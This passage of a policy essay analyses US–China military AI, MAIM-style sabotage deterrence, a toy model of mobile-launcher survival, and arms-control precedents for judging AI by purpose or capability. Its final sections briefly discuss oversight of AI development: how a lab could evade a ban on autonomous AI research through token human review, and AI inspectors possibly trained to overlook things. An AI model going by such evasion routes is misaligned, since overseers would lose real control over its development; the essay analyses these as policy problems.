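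Xiao also proposes that the two countries define and mutually recognise red lines for national security. This comes closer than any official text to what MIRI found missing from MAIM. Red lines alone would still leave many military uses of AI that neither government had condemned or accepted. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* took up these uses, with an American and a Chinese author each setting out steps the two countries could take on which are acceptable.

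In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China divided them into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable one can be highly autonomous as long as people remain in control and can suspend it. Ukraine's Hornet drone, which a crew launches towards a chosen area, would probably count as acceptable.

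A weapon must have all five features to meet the Chinese definition, so a ban based on it would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. This makes the definition unusually informative about what Beijing might tolerate, at least in conventional war. American negotiators could ask whether China stands by the definition and whether China would apply it to American weapons in the same way as to its own. They will have an opportunity in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

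## Whether many narrow advantages can add up to a bid for dominance

China's 2022 test for acceptable weapons applies to one weapon at a time. A state could build a hundred systems that each pass the test and still be able to disarm a rival with all of them combined. Software that finds missile trucks in satellite images would not be enough on its own, nor would an agent that breaks into military networks or a better missile interceptor. A rival might have good reasons to tolerate each of them and only later realize what they could do together.

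The argument that narrow advantages can add up to dominance complicates MAIM, whose proponents want to reserve sabotage for bids for strategic dominance through AI. A bid assembled from ordinary military programmes would have no clear beginning, and perhaps nobody would have planned it as a whole. If such a bid is possible, a rival can't decide what to tolerate by judging each system separately.

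### Why threats handle small steps badly

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, joked in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a child invented what strategists call salami tactics. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it and argues that he is not "in". If his parent lets that pass, he stands up and then begins to wade, until the parent is merely asking him not to go too far out. The name probably comes from Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian communist leader who claimed to have sliced away his rivals' party like a salami (Maass, *Salami Tactics*, 2021). Schelling thought both superpowers did something similar in each other's spheres of influence, starting "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and gradually doing more.

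Suppose a state would lose 10 units in a confrontation with its rival, and 3 units by accepting each of five steps the rival takes. Resisting any one step would do the state more harm than accepting it, so it accepts all five and loses 15. Resisting the first step would have been better, but the state would have had reason to do so only if it knew that four more were coming. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book, Schelling remarks that many territories are "just not worth a war", and the same is true of nearly all software updates.

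Responses that do little harm to the state using them can partly solve this problem. Covert sabotage that sets the state back 2 units is worth using against a step that would set it back 3, and the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder might work this way. But a state that used them against every small military advance would be sabotaging its rival constantly, which a rule of toleration should prevent.

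Waiting also makes the task harder. Lonergan distinguishes deterrence, which tries to preserve the status quo, from compellence, which tries to change what a rival is already doing. Once an army depends on a tracking system, its rival has to persuade it to give that system up, and governments resist that more than they resist leaving a project unstarted.

Wildeford and Delaney's earlier critique of MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describes a "salami slicing problem" in which a country progresses gradually along one path, towards superintelligence. An observer could at least try to measure how far the country had come. Narrow military advantages pose a slightly different problem because they belong to different services, contractors and budgets, so there may be no single trend to follow.

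### Three hundred launchers

A simple model shows how separate advantages combine. Suppose a country has 300 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an enemy strikes first. To retaliate, each launcher must stay hidden, receive its order and get its missile through the enemy's defences. If N is the number of launchers and h, c and d are the chances of success at the three steps, the expected number of missiles that get through is

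N × h × c × d

With a 90% chance at each step, this gives 300 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 219. Suppose AI helps the attacker cut some of those chances to 30%. All these percentages are invented for illustration.

| Steps cut to 30% | Missiles that get through if the steps are independent | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 210 | 270 |
| One | 73 | 30 | 90 |
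| Two | 24 | 0 | 90 |
| All three | 8 | 0 | 90 |

Each advance divides the surviving force by three. Any one of them alone leaves at least 73 missiles, enough to be catastrophic for any attacker, but all three together leave only 8. The first advance removes 146 missiles, the second 49, and the third 16. Removing 16 missiles from a force of 300 looks minor, yet that advance might be the one that tempts a reckless leader to attack.

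The second column assumes that the steps are independent, so a launcher that succeeds at one step is no more or less likely to succeed at the next. The last two columns drop that assumption. If the same well-run crews succeed at every step, as many as 90 missiles get through even after all three advances. If the launchers that hide best do so by keeping radio silence, they may be the ones that miss their orders, and possibly no missiles get through.

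Launchers may also fail together. If the three steps succeed or fail independently for each launcher, and each step has a 30% chance of success, the chance that no missile gets through is about 1 in 3,700. But a cyberattack on the command network might stop the order from reaching any launcher. If the order has a 30% chance of reaching every launcher and otherwise reaches none, the average number of missiles that get through is still 8, but the attacker has a 70% chance of escaping retaliation altogether and a 30% chance of facing about 27 missiles. Any sane government would still refuse that gamble, though the defender would have good reason to worry that an enemy might take it in a crisis.

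Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence trying to disable a nuclear arsenal would leave potentially dozens of warheads usable. Delaney also separates a "decisive" advantage, which lets a state achieve its aims against any opponent, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so at negligible cost. A country that expected 8 missiles to reach it might conceivably have a decisive advantage, but certainly not an overwhelming one.

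### Seven projects seen from Beijing

Chinese planners can find much in the current American programme that might add up to a bid for dominance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy, the same memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, calls for an "AI-first" force, describes military AI as a race and uses the word "dominance" six times in six pages. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

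The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects". The last column of the table is a guess at how a suspicious Chinese planner might see each one.

| Project | Stated purpose | A worst-case reading in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI | Drones that could search for launchers in large numbers |
| Agent Network | AI agents support commanders from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it | Less time between sighting a launcher and firing at it |
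| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations of war | A way to rehearse a first strike |
| Open Arsenal | Turns technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Attacks on a weakness before China can repair it |
| Project Grant | Moves deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" | Constant probing of Chinese forces |
| GenAI.mil | Gives three million staff access to leading AI models | Mostly office work |
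| Enterprise Agents | Automates administrative work | Mostly office work |

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department is developing Agent Network with three regional commands, including the one responsible for the Pacific. It says that the agents do not select or strike targets themselves. That should reassure people worried about accidental killing, but it does not make a Chinese launcher crew safer, because an officer who receives a good target in seconds can order the strike almost as fast as a machine could.

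The seven projects do not match the three steps of the launcher model well. Agent Network could help find launchers, and Open Arsenal might help break into command networks, although the strategy describes neither as a counterforce project. None of the seven is a missile-defence programme, but the United States is pursuing missile defence separately, and Hegseth's memorandum also accelerates initiatives listed in classified annexes. Chinese planners therefore cannot tell whether the missing capabilities are in the annexes, in another programme or not being developed at all.

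Recent military spending plans and combat use of AI would strengthen their suspicion. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites an American official's statement that the Maven targeting system supported strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or about 340 a day. It also reports that the administration asked to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. According to the analysis, earlier military AI consisted of separate projects, but commercial models, cloud computing and battlefield data are now becoming one lasting system on classified networks.

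Some Chinese scholars warn that military AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) argues that American military AI is spreading from conventional to nuclear forces and could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) argues that removing a rival's second-strike capability becomes "both a possibility and a temptation". Qi, who teaches at Peking University, thinks the great powers have to manage "vast and complex systems", and that a short list of strategic AI tools would miss most of the problem.

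Officials have said less. In March a spokesman for China's defence ministry opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of commercial models, and he made no threat. The Fudan analysis is mainly about who would be accountable for a mistaken strike. Nobody in these sources claims that the seven projects already amount to a disarming capability.

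Qi also concedes that both countries hope new technology will shift the balance in their favour, not merely preserve the status quo. An American planner could draw up a similar table from Chinese procurement notices. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that China's strength is in moving civilian techniques into its armed forces and then spreading them through follow-on contracts and experiments with doctrine.

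### Ogarkov and the reconnaissance-strike complex

The Soviet Union had to judge a combination of this sort in the 1970s and 1980s. NATO had far fewer tanks than the Warsaw Pact, and the Pentagon hoped that better electronics would make up the difference. In 1978 DARPA began Assault Breaker, a programme to link an airborne radar that could detect vehicles far behind the front with missiles that would scatter self-guiding munitions over them. The new element was connecting familiar radars, computers and missiles closely enough to hit a column of tanks before it moved on.

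Soviet officers called the combination a "reconnaissance-strike complex" and took it more seriously than many Americans did. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the army's newspaper in May 1984 that new conventional weapons could be at least ten times as destructive as older ones, bringing their effect close to that of weapons of mass destruction. The United States had hardly any such weapons in service at the time.

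Ogarkov wanted the Soviet Union to build its own precision weapons, which required computers and electronics that Soviet industry struggled to make. He lost his post in September 1984. Soviet spies stole a great deal of Western technology in those years, but Moscow did not publicly threaten to attack the laboratories or factories developing precision weapons. It reacted more sharply to a single nuclear weapon, the American Pershing II missile, which it feared could destroy its command posts with only minutes of warning. When Pershing IIs began to arrive in West Germany in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

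Assault Breaker never became a finished weapon. Two systems that grew out of it, the JSTARS radar aircraft and the ATACMS missile, were first used in combat against Iraq in 1991, 13 years after the programme began. Ogarkov had correctly predicted where the technology was heading, but he expected it to arrive sooner than it did.

His case is good evidence that a rival can notice the combined effect of ordinary programmes, and may do so before that effect exists. It is also evidence that the rival may respond by competing. The comparison with China is limited, because precision weapons threatened Soviet tank armies while thousands of Soviet nuclear warheads remained safe enough to deter an attack. China's arsenal is much smaller, so a combination of programmes that threatened its launchers would leave it less time to catch up.

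### Slow armies and short leads

The best practical reply to the accumulation argument is that armies take years to absorb new technology. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity because it has military effects only through the equipment and organisations that use it. She disputes the assumption that a country able to develop an advanced system will also adopt it successfully. She cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armies most with planning, logistics and organisation, and doubt that it can replace human judgement in the confusion of battle.

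The Pentagon's record supports her. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the January strategy was the department's third plan to accelerate AI in four years, and that it ordered the department's many branches to meet a four-year-old goal for sharing data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that the department has historically failed at adoption, not invention, and that without enforcement the strategy will produce only "pockets of excellence". Such pockets would do little to support the accumulation argument, which depends on systems working together.

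Drones present the same difficulty. In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The command needs authorisation from Congress and should reach an initial level of readiness by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A rival could be reassured that the command is not due to be ready sooner, or worried that the Pentagon has identified its main weakness and plans to create a command to fix it.

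Rivals will also use the time to adapt. In the launcher model, the success rates of the three steps are multiplied together. This makes accumulated advantages frightening, but it also means that China could triple the number of missiles that get through, from 8 to 24, by restoring any one step to 90%. It could choose the cheapest repair, perhaps a buried cable that carries launch orders. Tripling the number of launchers would have the same effect.

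The third reply is that the United States would not stay ahead long enough to exploit its advantages. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025 and saw no sudden jump that would widen the gap. They add that China could probably steal an American model, and that a nuclear power could harden its forces enough to keep a credible second strike without leading in AI.

But a lead in models is different from a lead in using them. Hegseth's strategy requires the military to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose the Pentagon manages this, while China gets an equivalent model six months later and takes two years to field it. The American military would then have the capability 29 months before China. If the Pentagon instead took two years to field the model and China took six months, China would have it a year earlier. So a six-month lead in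 the laboratory could turn into a long military lead or into none, depending on which military adopts technology faster. The Pentagon's past suggests that its 30-day target is optimistic, at least for anything more complicated than a chatbot.

A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, granted that rivals have less reason for sabotage when the gap between them is small and stable. The defender considers intelligence recursion a "bid for dominance" because it could suddenly widen that gap, while other kinds of AI development might not qualify.

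### If only superintelligence could bring dominance

On that view, a rival could tolerate all seven of Hegseth's projects and reserve its threats for fully autonomous AI research. Lu Chuanying makes a related distinction in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. Lu contrasts "narrow" AI, which engineers tailor to particular tasks, with general AI that could change even the distribution of power between states. The contrast helps explain why a government might treat the two kinds of AI differently, though Lu isn't proposing a rule for sabotage.

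The rule is attractive here mainly because a rival would not have to judge the combined effect of dozens of programmes it can barely see. Ogarkov's precision weapons also give the rule some support, because even a successful combination of narrow systems left the Soviet nuclear deterrent intact.

A superintelligence would probably use familiar means to defeat a nuclear power. Lonergan observes that even people who expect superintelligence describe its importance through its effects on other things, such as hacking, robotics and weapons. It would still need to find the launchers, block their orders or stop their missiles, though it might do all three at once.

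Speed matters because the defender can make repairs between advances. Suppose the attacker cuts one step's success rate to 30% every three years, and the defender needs two years to restore it. Only one step is weak at a time, so the defender can always expect at least 73 missiles to get through. If the attacker weakens all three steps within a year, the defender can expect only 8 to get through until the first repair is finished. Superintelligence is the most likely way to reach that pace, but a large enough conventional effort against a slow opponent could also reach it.

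General-purpose models also make the two kinds of AI harder to separate. Agent Network relies partly on the leading commercial AI companies, and the 30-day rule would bring each new generation of models into many military programmes at about the same time. One better model could improve target-finding, hacking and planning together, whereas a new radar and a new missile were once independent advances. The programmes would also share weaknesses, so a rival that corrupted the common model could damage several of them with one act of sabotage.

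Rivals can therefore safely tolerate narrow systems as long as they can repair their defences faster than new advantages accumulate. China could partly check whether it is keeping up, without spying on anyone, by using its own satellites and software to hunt for its own launchers during exercises. Turning the result into a threat would be much harder. If Beijing announced that it would sabotage American AI once fewer than 50 Chinese missiles could survive an attack and reach their targets, Washington would learn how many missiles it had to eliminate, and any later threat would reveal that it had nearly succeeded.

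## Judging military AI by its purpose or by its capability

A state that can't safely announce how many of its missiles must survive still needs a rule for deciding which foreign AI to leave alone. Under a purpose-based criterion, it would tolerate software for repairing hospital servers but not software for blinding a rival's warning radars. Under a capability-based criterion, it would also reject the hospital software if that software could blind the radars, whatever its purpose.

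Military vocabulary mixes purpose and capability. A glossary that American experts compiled for their dialogue with Tsinghua University (Brookings 2024) defines a lethal weapon by its "express purpose" of causing permanent damage, but an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and attack targets without further human input. On a literal reading, a drone with that ability is an autonomous weapon even if its crew always picks the target. Arms control law has used both criteria, sometimes combined, since long before the debate about AI.

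### Chemical weapons and permitted purposes

Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but the German army also used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. A treaty that banned every chemical able to kill would stop waterworks from using chlorine, while one that banned only chemicals with no peaceful use would let armies keep it.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), calls this the general purpose criterion. Article II of the treaty, on the OPCW website, permits peaceful work such as farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement.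 Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but an army breaks the treaty if it fires the same gas into an enemy trench.

Anyone can claim a good intention, so the type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the permitted purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent, but not ten tonnes. Some measurable limits support the purpose test. For example, a plant does not count as a weapons factory if the suspect chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3% of the output, and the plant is open to inspection.

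The treaty also has schedules, which list chemicals for inspectors to check, but the OPCW points out that these lists do not define chemical weapons. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 was not on any schedule at the time, yet the treaty already banned it. A rule based on purpose can cover inventions its drafters never imagined, which would be a great advantage in AI.

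Parts of this approach would carry over. When companies build exploits to test their own networks, their work resembles the protective work the treaty allows. The consistency requirement also has a counterpart, because a programme that finds thousands of software flaws and reports none to the software's makers is behaving like an attacker, whatever its charter says. Quantity is a much poorer guide for AI, because one copy of a model like Mythos Preview can serve for repair or attack and its owner can easily make more, whereas tonnes of nerve agent need a factory.

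Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a judgment about purpose can come late. Members can demand short-notice inspections of one another, but none did so in the first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. The chlorine was clearly a weapon under the treaty's purpose test, but that judgment came only after people had died from it. A state that fears losing its independence to a rival's AI would want that judgment earlier.

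### Uranium enrichment and training compute

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Governments that did not trust Iran's stated purpose also negotiated limits on its capability. *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2015) lists the main limits. For 15 years Iran could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67% or stockpile more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and for ten years it could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment. The aim was to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

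A cap on the enrichment level alone would not have been enough, because a country with a large stock of power-station fuel and plenty of centrifuges could quickly enrich the fuel to weapons grade. The negotiators therefore limited both. Measured in centrifuge work, power-station fuel is already roughly two-thirds of the way to weapons-grade uranium. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs, and enrichment removes the others. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 810 of the other 993 atoms to reach 3.67%, and then all but about one of the remaining 184 to reach the 90% typical of weapons. By the common yardstick of 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb, the 300 kg limit was less than a third of the fuel Iran would have needed for one.

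The limits depended on continued agreement. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. In June 2026, after the war, the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. That autumn, Iran still refused to send the material abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

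Iran's diplomats in Vienna have since objected that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument caps enrichment at 3%, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). They are right about the NPT, whose text contains no percentage. Iran is invoking a right based on purpose to reject a limit based on capability, and Beijing or Washington could do the same if a rival tried to limit its AI.

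In AI rules, the closest equivalent to an enrichment level is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. Developers that cross either threshold must meet duties such as reporting serious incidents, but neither law bans training above it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

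Regulators like to use compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and large amounts require large data centres. But it is a less stable measure than enrichment. The amount of uranium-235 in a bomb depends mostly on physics. The compute needed for a given level of language-model performance falls as methods improve, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained at the European threshold, a developer could match it with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, and escape the extra duties. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would subject more companies to the rules.

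Compute thresholds also miss most military tuning. A tuning job of the size estimated earlier for ChatBIT takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 2.5-millionth of the European threshold. European Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This purpose-based exemption excludes the systems that a rival would most want a capability-based law to cover.

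Enriched uranium is also easier to negotiate over because its owner can reverse the enrichment. Inspectors can watch technicians dilute the uranium and then measure what is in the containers. A developer, however, could delete a model in front of inspectors and still keep a copy.

### Tests "in an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty of 1972 regulated equipment by its purpose, its capability and how it was tested. Each side had to limit its defences against strategic missiles but could freely defend against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, although both kinds of defence use radars and interceptors. The treaty classed a radar as an ABM radar if its owner had built and deployed it for that role. Neither side could give its other equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles, or test that equipment "in an ABM mode".

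The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records the American delegation's own reading. An interceptor would count as tested in this mode if, for example, it flew against a target that moved like a strategic missile. A radar would count if it measured a cooperative target of that kind during re-entry. The Americans exempted radars used to keep tests safe or record what happened in them.

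The exemption soon led to a dispute. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking strategic missiles during tests. The radar might have been recording the tests, or the Soviets might have been starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence. The Soviets replied that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for instrumentation, which was close to what the Americans had said. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the treaty's consultative body, told the U.S. Senate in 1979 that the American statement "may have hurt us". Even so, the tracking stopped soon after the United States complained.

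The two sides then tightened the wording. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) records that a radar was not being tested in an ABM mode merely because a strategic missile had passed through its field of view. Radars built and used only as instruments remained exempt, but the most powerful of them could be located only at agreed test ranges.

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) went further by barring both sides from launching strategic missiles towards an ABM test range, or ABM interceptors at it, while air defence equipment there was operating. If an unidentified aircraft forced one side to switch that equipment on during a launch, that side had to notify the other within 30 days. Of all the rules in the treaty's history, this may be the most useful model for AI, because each side only had to determine whether a radar was running, not what it was for.

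A limit on powerful radars that made exceptions for certain purposes worked much less well. The sides had agreed not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, above a set power and antenna size, except for purposes such as tracking objects in space. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites, but Washington believed it was a missile-warning radar, which the treaty allowed only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

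The Federation of American Scientists concluded in 1984 that the dispute over the radar came down to interpreting intent. Four years later, the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that American negotiators were still demanding that the Soviets demolish it. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty, by which time it had taken six years to settle the purpose of one enormous building that was visible from space.

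In the 1990s the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles, and the argument moved to capability. Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the 1972 negotiators had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km as strategic. A literal reading of the treaty might therefore cover defences against China's CSS-2, a regional missile with a range of 3,500 km. Washington proposed to count an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated the ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. Russia objected that an interceptor might be able to stop Russian missiles without having been tested against one.

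The 1997 compromise allowed interceptors slower than 3 km per second if the sides tested them only against targets below agreed limits on speed and range. For faster interceptors, each side would judge its own compliance with the treaty, so Russia would have had to rely on American judgement about the systems it feared most. The compromise never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

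An AI agreement could borrow the idea by banning tests in a "counterforce mode". States could develop image recognition and hacking tools, but could not practise tracking a rival's real missile launchers or breaking into a replica of its nuclear command network. Such tests would be harder to observe than ABM tests, which involved visible missiles and radars, because engineers can test tracking software on recorded images in a locked room. Russia's objection also applies strongly to AI. Mythos Preview learned to build exploits without being trained specifically to do so, so a rule based on demonstrated capability would have allowed the model until somebody tested it for that skill.

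### Six cases under both criteria

The table applies a simple version of each test to cases from earlier sections. Under the purpose test, states would tolerate AI that its owner says is for defence, intelligence or ordinary war, and oppose AI meant to disarm or permanently dominate a rival. Under the capability test, they would oppose AI that could cripple critical infrastructure, expose hidden nuclear forces or carry out AI research by itself.

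| Case | Purpose test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-defence models | **Tolerates a danger:** the same model can build exploits | **Condemns something harmless:** repairs to browsers and servers |
| Intelligence analysis | **Tolerates a danger** once sightings arrive fast enough for targeting | **Condemns something harmless:** fast software used only to count silos |
| Fine-tuned open-weight models | **Tolerates a danger:** rehearsing attacks on a cyber range | Tolerates weak ones such as ChatBIT; **condemns something harmless** when a strong one fills in medical records |
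| Self-guiding drones | Tolerates them, reasonably | Tolerates them one at a time; **tolerates a danger** if a vast force could hunt launchers |
| Launcher tracking | **Tolerates a danger** if the owner says the targets are conventional missiles | Opposes it, with good reason |
| Military-tuned frontier models | **Tolerates a danger:** staff can give a planning tool other work | **Condemns something harmless:** travel forms, and the civilian versions |

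The purpose test errs mostly by being too lenient, because a purpose can change overnight and is hard for outsiders to see. Converting a pesticide plant to make nerve agent takes time and equipment, but an NSA analyst could switch a model from checking an American network to probing a Chinese one by changing a few lines of instructions. Contracts and usage policies offer some evidence of purpose, but they can change easily too, as when the Pentagon rewrote its terms for every AI supplier with a single memorandum.

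The capability test errs mostly by being too strict, because civilian and military models share most of their abilities. By September 2026, a limit low enough to exclude Mythos Preview would also have excluded an open-weight model from Zhipu that anyone could download. A stricter limit would start to exclude the coding assistants that ordinary companies use. Self-guiding drones are easier to judge because their guidance software is narrow and armies use it where others can see it.

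False alarms matter much more under MAIM than under most laws, because sabotaging a harmless data centre could start a war, while a chemical inspector who visits an innocent factory only wastes a day. Suppose a state examines 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which five are real bids for dominance, and its test classifies both real bids and harmless projects correctly 95% of the time. It would catch about five bids and wrongly flag about 50 harmless projects. If it sabotaged every project it flagged, around nine in ten of its targets would be harmless. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

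Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would voluntarily observe capability limits. They reject proposals to halt development once models show dangerous skills such as hacking, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and nobody could verify the halt. This objection is persuasive for cyber operations, since both the United States and China want models that can hack. It is weaker where a capability also threatens its owner, as uncontrolled AI research might.

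### Limits on targets and effects

States could instead tolerate a rival's models and object only to certain uses of them. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should not use computer attacks to intentionally damage critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is voluntary. It applies equally to human hackers and AI agents, so better models do not make it obsolete.

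Recent proposals would also protect other targets, such as missile submarines in Stefanick's article and verification satellites in the Council on Foreign Relations' proposal. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a call for governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers, including the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, suggested a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

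A promise to leave nuclear command networks alone would fit this approach well. The NSA could keep its copy of Mythos and the PLA could keep DeepSeek, provided neither used them in the other's nuclear networks. Each side would benefit from the other's restraint even if it distrusted the other's motives. The 1985 understanding suggests adding a rule that if an AI agent enters a protected network by accident, its owner must report the intrusion within an agreed time, preferably hours.

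Specifying which networks the rule protects is difficult. Nuclear and conventional forces share satellites and communications links, so a state that published a full list would reveal its most sensitive systems to its rivals. If it kept the list secret, a rival could break the rule by accident. A state could also declare that nearly all its military networks carried nuclear orders, but its rivals would then probably ignore the rule.

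Rules about effects also have a gap, because an intruder can prepare an attack without causing damage. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport organisations, and had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis, which Beijing denied. Since the 2015 norm forbids damage but not access, China could argue that it had not broken the norm even if the report was accurate. Sabotage would come too late to deter such an attack if it began only after the attack had an effect.

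### Limits on how developers build AI

MAIM's proponents would rather draw the line at a method of development, intelligence recursion, whether the new model is meant for medicine or war. The idea has some support in both countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

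Other proposals would intervene earlier. Scher and colleagues' draft would cap training compute and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and MIRI favoured limits on chips or computing power. Both would restrict the next generation of ChatGPT Mil as well as the public version, but the small models that guide drones would fall well within the limits.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors to check for recursion without giving away secrets. An AI would examine the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the site was creating a new destabilising model. Human inspectors might learn or leak too much, but an AI could be wiped afterwards. They call the idea speculative. Each government would also need to trust the inspecting model, but would have reason to suspect that the other had trained it to overlook something.

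A laboratory could also get around a ban on "fully autonomous" research by giving people a token role. Suppose AI agents at a laboratory propose 96,000 changes to the next model each day, and ten employees spend five minutes on each change they review. Working eight hours a day, they could review 960 changes, or 1% of the total. The laboratory could still truthfully say that people helped design the model. Negotiators could require human approval for every change, but employees could then approve them in batches.

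Development rules also don't cover narrow systems such as launcher-tracking software. Governments could formally cover that case by combining a ban on recursion with a promise not to track dispersed launchers. But they could still use ordinary models to collect exploits for each other's power grids and save them for a war.
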